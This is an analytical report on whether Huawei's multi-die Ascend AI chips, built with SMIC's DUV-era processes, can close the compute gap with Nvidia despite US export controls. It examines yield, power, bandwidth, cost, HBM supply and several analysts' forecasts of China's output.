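# Western analysts' doubts that Chinese chiplets will close the AI compute gap

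## How could joining older chips get around export controls?

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and the machines that make them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, instead puts two pieces of silicon made with an older process into one package, then links hundreds or thousands of packages into one computer. If enough older silicon could do the work of newer silicon, the controls would be much less effective. Most of the Western analysts who have studied this approach doubt that it will close the computing gap with Nvidia, the American market leader, before 2030, but they agree less about how much that should reassure Washington.

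### What goes into an AI chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round wafer of silicon, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. People use "chip" for both a bare die and the finished package that a customer buys.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), though the names no longer measure any part of the chip. The more useful measure is how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million with N+3, its densest process in volume production, which analysts class between 7 nm and 5 nm. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, on a process that fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and computing.

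Yield is the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall evenly across the wafer at a density of D per unit area, a die of area A has no defects with a probability of roughly e^(−DA), so yield drops exponentially as die area grows. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone-sized dies (137 mm²) work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies do at the same defect rate.

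Logic dies do the arithmetic, and they sit idle unless memory supplies data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the logic die. Thousands of very fine wires connect the two through an interposer, a slab of silicon underneath them. Advanced packaging means joining dies and memory this closely, so that they behave as one chip. A chiplet is a die designed to be joined in this way. Nvidia needs advanced packaging as much as Huawei does, because lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 mm².

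### What the controls deny China

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019. The following year the United States extended its rules to foreign factories that use American technology, and TSMC had to stop. SMIC took over the work. Its lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, are the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind, because China cannot buy the newest kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV). DUV machines need far more exposures than EUV machines to print the finest layers, which slows production and raises costs.

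Many DUV machines still reach China. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that the rules bar sales of advanced DUV machines only to named Chinese firms. It also found that the Dutch toolmaker ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems, the more capable type, to China in 2024.

Memory was the last to be restricted, in December 2024, when the Biden administration limited sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the rule. Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign HBM before it took effect, and Chinese memory makers are only now starting to produce their own in volume. Washington has since relaxed the ban on finished chips with a rule of 14 January 2026 that eased sales of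 some advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Three ways of adding silicon

The debate about Chinese "chiplets" often runs together three techniques that need different skills.

Dies can sit side by side on a shared interposer in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way, and Huawei's current chips also have two logic dies.

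Finished packages can also work together in a scale-up system, a group of chips on a network fast enough for them to share one workload closely. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable product links 72 in a single rack. The hard parts of building such a system are networking, software and power, and it requires no extra work at the packaging plant.

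Dies can also be stacked, as HBM already does with memory. Stacking logic on logic is harder because signals must cross between the layers almost as quickly as they would within one die. That requires hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on the two faces without solder. Huawei's version, LogicFolding, starts in phone chips and is not due in the Ascend line until 2030.

### The argument for circumvention

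In October 2024, CSIS published an early and influential version of the argument that chiplets could get around export controls. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch distinguished two Chinese responses to the controls. A company can "design out" American technology by finding another supplier for the same thing, or "design around" a controlled technology by developing something that makes it unnecessary. Their main example of designing around was advanced packaging. They wrote that chiplets could yield systems that "perform like those containing leading-edge semiconductors" without the machines needed to make those semiconductors.

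The case for joining smaller dies starts with yield. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, enough wafer area for a hundred 800 mm² dies would give about 12 good ones. The same area cut into 400 mm² dies, about 35% of which would work by the formula, would give some 70 good dies, or 35 pairs. Because the factory tests the dies first and joins only the good ones, a defect wastes half as much silicon. The factory gets nearly three times as many chips of the same total size, before any losses in joining.

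N+3 fits half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC's process for Rubin, so joining two N+3 dies provides about as many transistors as one Rubin die of equal size. This comparison leaves out electricity, memory and the cost of the extra wafers. It also assumes that Nvidia uses only one die per chip, when it already uses more.

China also has extensive packaging experience. For decades Western chip companies treated packaging as a cheap final step and sent it abroad, much of it to Chinese firms. Whitney and colleagues put China's share of the value added in assembly, testing and packaging at 38%, the largest of any country. They counted 134 such plants there in 2021, 28% of the world's total. Four of the ten largest contract packaging firms by 2024 revenue were headquartered in China, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

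Some of the packaging know-how is American, and the US can no longer take it back. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) describes how the US chip designer AMD sold 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu, a large Chinese packager, in a 2016 deal. The plants received a permanent, royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology, which they can use for any customer. Huawei's chip design arm is an important customer of Tongfu. But the licence covers technology that advanced packaging builds on, not today's most advanced methods, and Wilcox found no public filing showing that Tongfu has used AMD's technology for anyone but AMD.

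More companies in more countries can build packaging equipment than chipmaking equipment, because packaging works at the scale of microns, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre scale of chip fabrication. Whitney and colleagues concluded that new controls on packaging would hurt American firms more than Chinese ones, and recommended investing in packaging at home instead. Two months later, the December 2024 rules added some advanced packaging equipment to the restricted list but left large gaps. According to Epoch AI's 2026 inventory of hybrid bonding tools, the machines that fill the vertical wiring with copper are controlled, but those that align and bond the dies or inspect the result are not. Besi, the Dutch leader in one class of bonder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter, though that figure covers all its products.

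China is stronger at packaging chips than at building the machines for it. CSET found that Chinese firms had 7% of the world market for advanced packaging tools in 2024, against 65% for American firms, excluding bonding machines, which CSET counts separately. In its 2026 update, CSET reported that China had lost some market share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. The United States and its allies could still constrain a Chinese packaging industry that depends on imported machines, if they agreed to.

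The 2024 report's best examples in support of its central claim were a flash memory chip from the Chinese firm YMTC, which uses hybrid bonding, and the Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency-mining chip with memory bonded to logic. Both are real products that show skill, but neither is anything like a large AI chip. They are vertical stacks that include memory, which runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better. Whitney and colleagues themselves noted that few Chinese chiplet designs had become physical products, that good yields at scale would be a key challenge, and that Taiwan led the field. They also disclosed that two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. Toolmakers lose sales when export controls tighten.

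Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) raise the same worry in *The Lithography Loophole*, a later study for the American Enterprise Institute. They expect China's several hundred DUV machines to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which Huawei will then package into AI chips. But they propose a different remedy, which is to restrict the DUV machines and the servicing that keeps them running, cutting off the supply of dies before anyone can join them.

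### The Ascend chips

Huawei uses this technique in its Ascend chips. The 910B, from 2022, has one logic die. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, joins two, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that both models use the same die. The 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, also joins two dies, but they are smaller, at roughly 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm².

Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise yield. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which made them for Huawei through an intermediary in breach of the controls, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC. The 910C is therefore weaker evidence for the circumvention argument than it looks, and the 950 is a better test. The 910C shows that Huawei can join two large dies and sell the result, but not that China can make enough good dies to join.

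### Who the analysts are

Seven organisations supply most of the evidence on whether the method works.

- CSIS: Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre, draws on government and industry contacts. His March 2025 report, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, concludes that controls can slow Huawei and SMIC at best. He was not part of the team behind the 2024 packaging report.
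- CSET examines the technical documents of Chinese chips. By 2024 it was tracking more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese organisations.
- The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR): McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Chris McGuire is CFR's senior fellow for China and emerging technologies.
- RAND, a policy research organisation: Lennart Heim has written there on computing power as a resource that states compete for.
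- Epoch AI models how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia each produce.
- SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research and consulting firm, estimates what individual factories turn out.
- TechInsights takes chips apart to find out who made the pieces, and compiles sales data on chipmaking tools.

These sources are not fully independent. Epoch AI builds on SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory production, and CSET's market-share figures come from TechInsights data.

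### What CSET concluded about Huawei

In CSET's most direct assessment, from June 2024, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen compared Huawei's 910B with the original 910. Huawei advertised a rise from 320 to 400 trillion operations per second. CSET attributed half of the increase to a faster clock, a quarter to an extra computing unit in each core, and a quarter to Huawei counting operations that it had previously left out. Counted the same way, the original would have scored 340 trillion, so the 910B was only about 1.2 times as fast. By comparison, Nvidia had tripled performance between its A100 and H100 chips.

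The 910B also had fewer working cores than the older chip, 20 to 25 instead of 30 to 32. CSET could not tell whether SMIC's yields were so poor that Huawei had to switch off faulty cores, or whether Huawei had designed a smaller die to get more chips from SMIC's limited supply of wafers. Both explanations point to a manufacturing weakness. The redesign had taken Huawei at least two years. CSET called the 910B a true alternative to the A100 but still judged that Huawei was falling behind.

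The 910C that Huawei shipped joins two dies, although Feldgoise and Dohmen had earlier inferred that Huawei had given up on doubling the chip, perhaps because of manufacturing trouble. They based this on documents that first listed 50 cores for the 910C, twice the 910B's number, and later only 24.

CSET has said little about chiplets. The 2024 study mentions packaging only in its conclusion, as one of the innovations Huawei would need to make up for the manufacturing advances it cannot buy. Dohmen (2025) discussed chiplets in two sentences of *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, where she spoke for herself and not for CSET. She said Chinese companies were turning to chiplet packaging to build more powerful chips from weaker ones, and that it helped them hold down design and manufacturing costs. She did not estimate how much performance they could recover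 that way.

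## What do multi-die designs lose in yield, power, bandwidth and cost?

### Yield

The yield formula, e^(−DA), also shows how much wafer a factory uses for each working die. Epoch AI's example of a Huawei phone chip, with a 70% yield at 137 mm², implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the wafer area rises much faster than the die area:

| Die area | Share of dies that work | Wafer area per working die |
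|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 200 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 1,130 mm² |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 3,760 mm² |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 6,400 mm² |

Making 800 mm² of working logic takes about 6,400 mm² of wafer as a single die, but only 2,270 mm² as two tested 400 mm² dies if no packages fail. In early 2025, industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of Huawei's 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, the two-die design needs 3,020 mm², and it would use less silicon than the single die unless about two-thirds of the packages failed. These figures exclude memory, which is Huawei's scarcest component and which a failed package can also waste.

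The inputs are illustrative but close to what CSIS heard about N+2, SMIC's older 7 nm process. A wafer held about 80 dies the size of the 910B (665 mm²), of which about 16, or 20%, worked fully. By the formula, that corresponds to a 72% yield for a 137 mm² die, slightly above the 50–70% that CSIS reported for SMIC's phone chips. Sixteen good dies make eight pairs, which packaging losses reduced to about six 910Cs per wafer. Nvidia's yield on TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020 was about 41.5%.

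The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%. CSIS's sources said it was still 20%, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked below full performance. A company can sometimes sell a die with defects, although the formula counts it as lost, because an AI chip contains many copies of the same core and the faulty ones can be switched off. Nvidia routinely sells such dies as lesser models, but CSIS heard that Huawei's customers had little interest in them.

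Huawei used smaller dies in the 950 than in the 910C, cutting the logic area by 40%. By the same arithmetic, this doubles the yield at Epoch AI's defect rate and reduces the wafer area needed for each pair of good dies by 70%, from about 7,500 mm² to 2,270 mm².

### What the Kirin 9030 revealed about N+3

The phone chip that Epoch AI discusses is from the N+2 generation, but the 950 uses N+3. Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows N+3's defect rate. Most of the physical evidence about N+3 comes from another phone chip, the Kirin 9030, which laboratories have cut open and measured. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the chip's process as N+3 and found it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes.

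SemiAnalysis then did its own teardown. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. N+3 was slightly denser, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against N6's 107.7 million. Reaching that density without EUV machines is an achievement, but N6 is several generations old.

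SMIC needs extra manufacturing steps to reach this density. The finest wires on the chip repeat every 32.5 nm, which is too close for a DUV machine to print in one exposure. SMIC prints a coarser set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, so two lines of film remain for each one it printed. It then repeats the process to get four. On N6, the equivalent layer needs only the first doubling. Each added step creates another chance for the layers to be misaligned.

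Misalignment is especially harmful in the wiring. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* explains that yield there can collapse abruptly once errors exceed what the design tolerates, whereas transistor problems tend to degrade performance gradually. The article quotes TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who expected "significant yield challenges" from the tight wiring. Even after N+3 appeared, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, still regarded N+2 as China's most stable and best-yielding advanced process.

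N+3 is also less efficient than newer processes. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. A phone core is a poor guide to the exact ratio in an AI chip. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's core design and the rest from the process, since newer processes run at a lower voltage for a given speed and fit more transistors in the same area. Joining dies can make up for the missing transistors, but it doesn't lower the voltage.

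### Is N+3 good enough for AI chips?

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that SMIC's N+3 process "will not be a viable solution for data center AI chips". It accepted that SMIC could make a production-quality phone chip, but expected the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process to ruin too many of the much larger dies that AI chips need.

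Huawei was already mass-producing such a chip, the Ascend 950PR. This first version of the 950 entered volume production in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that its logic dies use N+3. SemiAnalysis had one to test by October, and in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) timed how long each core took to read data from the same memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, which matched the chip's two dies. The chip they tested had 28 cores for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work in AI.

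So the March judgement is wrong if "viable" means that the process can make a working data-centre chip. But TechInsights meant commercially viable, and it allowed that China might continue with N+3 out of national pride even if the process never became profitable. Testing a chip does not show how many dies SMIC discarded to make it, and a company with state backing can keep selling a product whose yield would put a private competitor out of business.

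The best public clue to the yield is the number of versions of the 950. Shan and Patel found many, with different core counts, memory stack heights and cache sizes, though some may exist only for testing. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, because some have defects and others run too slowly or use too much power. Huawei therefore sorts both by quality, a practice called binning, and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. Nvidia bins only the logic. The extra sorting suggests that Huawei cannot discard many parts, but it does not give a yield figure.

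Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that about 20% of the AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, meet their target specification, although some of the rest could still go into lesser products. CSIS reported the same 20% yield for Huawei's large dies a year or so earlier, though the comparison is rough.

TechInsights was more optimistic about small dies by May, when it said in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that a smaller die with advanced packaging would give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and a commercially viable product. This is compatible with its March assessment if that one applies to dies of Nvidia's size. Each of the 950's dies is 400 mm², about three times the size of a phone chip and half the size of Nvidia's. Making a smaller die let Huawei avoid the problem TechInsights had identified, but the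 chip is weaker as a result.

That solution gets harder to repeat as Huawei tries to get more performance from each package. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the remaining gain, a factor of about 3.3, would have to come from larger dies or more of them, which would lower yields or add joints that can fail.

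Huawei may still keep to its schedule. In *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника*, Jin (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT that the Ascend 960 was ahead of schedule and twice as fast as its predecessor. But Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC plans to enlarge packages from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, and Nvidia can fill them with denser silicon.

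### Power

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weak chips by using many of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), written for SemiAnalysis in April, compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each of Huawei's 910Cs had about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the system had more than five times as many chips.

| CloudMatrix 384 compared with GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
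|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (16-bit) | almost 2× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1× |
| Total power | 4.1× |
| Power per operation | 2.5× |
| Power per unit of memory bandwidth | 1.9× |

Huawei's complete system was more powerful than Nvidia's, and Patel and colleagues called its network arguably a generation ahead. But the system used 2.5 times as much electricity per operation. Older silicon and the network are more likely causes than the two-die package, which cannot explain the difference because Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies as well. Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables. Huawei's system spans 16 racks, which is too far for copper alone, so it needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 chips in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

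TSMC made most of the 910C's dies, so SMIC's manufacturing doesn't explain these figures. The comparison is also with Blackwell, and Nvidia claims that Blackwell's successor, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt.

Patel and colleagues thought the extra power mattered little in China, which they saw as short of silicon rather than electricity. American AI companies struggle to get enough electricity for their data centres, but China has added as much capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. It can therefore accept an inefficient system in exchange for a larger one.

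Cheap electricity is a good answer to the complaint about power, but it makes the difficulty of producing dies more important. CloudMatrix contains 768 logic dies and Nvidia's rack 144, and for the same amount of arithmetic Huawei needs roughly three times as many. The argument also applies only where electricity is plentiful. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reported that Huawei was taking its newer systems of 8,192 chips abroad, where customers will have to find the power themselves.

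### Bandwidth

Those newer systems, called Atlas 950, lack the non-blocking network that CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack both have. In a non-blocking network, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips it is sending to.

That becomes impractical because the network has to carry far more data between the two halves of a larger system. If every chip in one half of Nvidia's rack sends 0.9 terabytes per second to the other half, the 36 chips send about 32 terabytes per second in total. In an Atlas 950, 4,096 chips would each send 1 terabyte per second, so the network would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes per second between the halves, over 120 times as much. That would require a huge number of switches and optical modules, all of which use power and sometimes fail.

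Huawei instead connected its chips in a hierarchy. According to Epoch AI, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip crosses several links shared with other traffic. The advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. The rate at which data arrives at a distant chip at busy times depends on the traffic, and Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to calculate it.

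Nvidia's design also has a weakness, because the bandwidth available to each Blackwell chip drops from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second when data leaves the rack. Nvidia's network is clearly better for a job that fits on 72 chips. When a job needs thousands, the better choice between Huawei's shared links and Nvidia's slower connections outside the rack depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

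Workloads with small messages should lose the least performance. Many current AI models are divided into "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips, known as wide expert parallelism, gives the model more total memory and each chip less to do, which suits a system of many weak chips. It generates heavy traffic, but Huawei reports that 96% of the messages are only two bytes long, so how fast a chip can send and receive messages matters more than the bandwidth of each link. A workload that keeps moving large blocks of data between distant chips would lose much more performance.

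Bandwidth is also a problem inside the package. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second between memory and logic, half as much as the 910C does. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used a slower kind of memory because it could not get enough HBM, and points to a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Shan and Patel, however, describe the memory as HBM.

Whichever is right, Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory delays it less. To generate the answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei designed the 950DT for this stage, with the same logic dies and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

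### Cost

Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip. The B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, and costs roughly $40,000. The 950DT performs 2 quadrillion and has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

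Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 (4 terabytes per second against 8) at half the price, so the two offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT could be reasonable value for a company that mainly needs to generate answers, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of that work, even though the chip's arithmetic is far weaker.

Both results depend on the assumed price. At $30,000, the 950DT would be about five times worse per dollar on arithmetic and a third worse on bandwidth. At $10,000, it would be 1.7 times worse on arithmetic and twice as good on bandwidth. The comparison also leaves out electricity, networking and software quality. Uko reported Huawei's marketing claim that the 950PR has 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20, reportedly at a quarter of the cost. But Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with export controls, so beating it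 is weak evidence of how Huawei's chips compare with the B300.

Rubin will probably break the tie in bandwidth per dollar. With 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, it would offer more per dollar than a $20,000 950DT at any price below $110,000.

A chip's price may also be a poor guide to what it costs China. Nvidia's price includes a large profit, while Huawei could sell below cost for strategic reasons. Ascend dies also take up wafers that SMIC could use for other chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that only a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity went to Ascend dies, because phone chips, which yield better, made more business sense. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, the wafer area needed for one pair of good 950 dies would produce about 11 or 12 working phone chips.

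## How do analysts estimate China's AI compute output?

Analysts estimate China's output by following production from the wafer to the finished chip. They multiply the number of wafers SMIC devotes to AI chips by the number of dies on each wafer and the share that work, then divide by the number of dies each chip needs. They do a similar sum for HBM. Whichever runs out first limits how many packages Huawei can assemble, and some of those fail:

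finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Analysts estimate total compute by multiplying the number of finished chips by the performance of each. They usually express performance in H100-equivalents, which are calculated by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

CSIS calculated the logic-die part of this estimate in March 2025. SMIC aimed to process 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year. If every wafer went to Ascend chips, with 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, SMIC would make 800,000 working dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to give Ascend all its capacity, but at the 75% packaging yield, even a quarter of that capacity would produce about 900,000 finished 910Cs a year.

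Estimates based on memory supply are much lower. Each 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so making 400,000 a month would take 3.2 million stacks a month. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million in all of 2026.

### The die bank

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei had a stock of Ascend dies from TSMC, so it did not have to rely on SMIC for them. Analysts call this stock the die bank. Epoch AI identifies Sophgo as the intermediary that ordered the dies and estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million.

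Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. SemiAnalysis later put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives about 3 million, with as much computing power as roughly 1 million H100s. That is plausible because 3 million dies make 1.5 million 910Cs, each with about 80% of an H100's peak performance. Together they would equal 1.2 million H100s, or 0.9 million if a quarter of the packages fail. For comparison, RAND noted that estimates of smuggled AI chips typically ran to tens of thousands.

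TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown confirms where Huawei got these parts, but it cannot show how many Huawei had.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the die bank to run out within nine months. It did not expect this to hold Huawei back, because by then SMIC would be able to make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

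### Why memory sets the total

Huawei also had a stock of foreign memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese firms had acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their enforcement.

SemiAnalysis calculated that with enough HBM for every die, Huawei could have made about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2025 and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. It also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. While HBM is this scarce, whether SMIC's yield is 20% or 40% makes little difference to total output.

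Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports a Citrini Research forecast that CXMT would finish 2026 with capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month, 25,000 fewer than its American rival Micron. But HBM requires extra equipment to run vertical connections through each die and to stack the dies, and in 2025 CXMT had not yet installed what it needed to convert its ordinary lines to HBM.

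Forecasts of CXMT's conversion to HBM vary widely. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The Korean outlet MK reported a plan for about 60,000, or 20% of CXMT's production, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the current generation of CXMT's HBM was delayed to the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT had sent samples to Huawei, but Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

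CXMT has less reason than Huawei to hurry into making HBM. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CXMT's chief executive credited higher output and a shortage that had raised memory prices. With ordinary memory selling this well, CXMT gives up a good deal in sales for each wafer it moves to HBM.

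Prices also point to a shortage. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). That is nearly twice the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed. At the new price, Nvidia's B300 offers about six times as much arithmetic per dollar, and nearly twice the memory bandwidth.

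Huawei does not seem to expect Chinese HBM to solve the problem soon. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei reportedly asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The chip is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

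### The forecasts

| Forecast | Published | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Chips in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese HBM only) | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | under 3%, falling to 1% |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, 4%, 2% |
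| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | under 4% in 2026 |

The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's Ascend chips is by far the lowest for 2025. SemiAnalysis thought it was far too low. The department may have counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would leave out any chips built with dies from the die bank.

McGuire intended his high case to be very aggressive. He took 400,000 as the top of the public estimates for 2025 and doubled it to 800,000. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a much lower forecast of 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. The closest figure in SemiAnalysis's report is 250,000–300,000, which is how many 910Cs CXMT's memory could support in 2026. He appears to have mistaken this 2026 figure for a 2025 forecast.

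The mistake makes his median case look too low for 2025 and his high case about right. It does not overturn his conclusion, because even the high case gives Huawei only 5% of Nvidia's compute. Huawei's share then falls even though its output grows, because he assumes Nvidia will make 50% more chips each year and that each generation will be much more powerful than the last.

McGuire also converted his high case into complete systems. By 2027, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger Atlas 950s, compared with almost 300,000 racks for Nvidia.

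### How Epoch AI gets its figure for 2026

Epoch AI starts from the kinds of memory Huawei can get and assigns each to the chip it fits. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. The 950 performs 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1.979 quadrillion, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C cannot do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit rate with the H100's instead, which gives about 0.8.

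| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 884,000 |

This is very close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei would reach only 6%.

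Epoch AI bases its 910C figure on the memory stockpile. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of these, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory met some of the demand in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

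Only 14% of the compute in this estimate comes from chips with Chinese HBM. About 43% depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The remaining 43% comes from the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is similar to LPDDR, the kind used in phones, because the chip entered volume production when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and has not explained how or where it is made. If Shan and Patel are right that it is HBM, Huawei either has more HBM than Epoch AI has found or has too little to make 750,000 of these chips.

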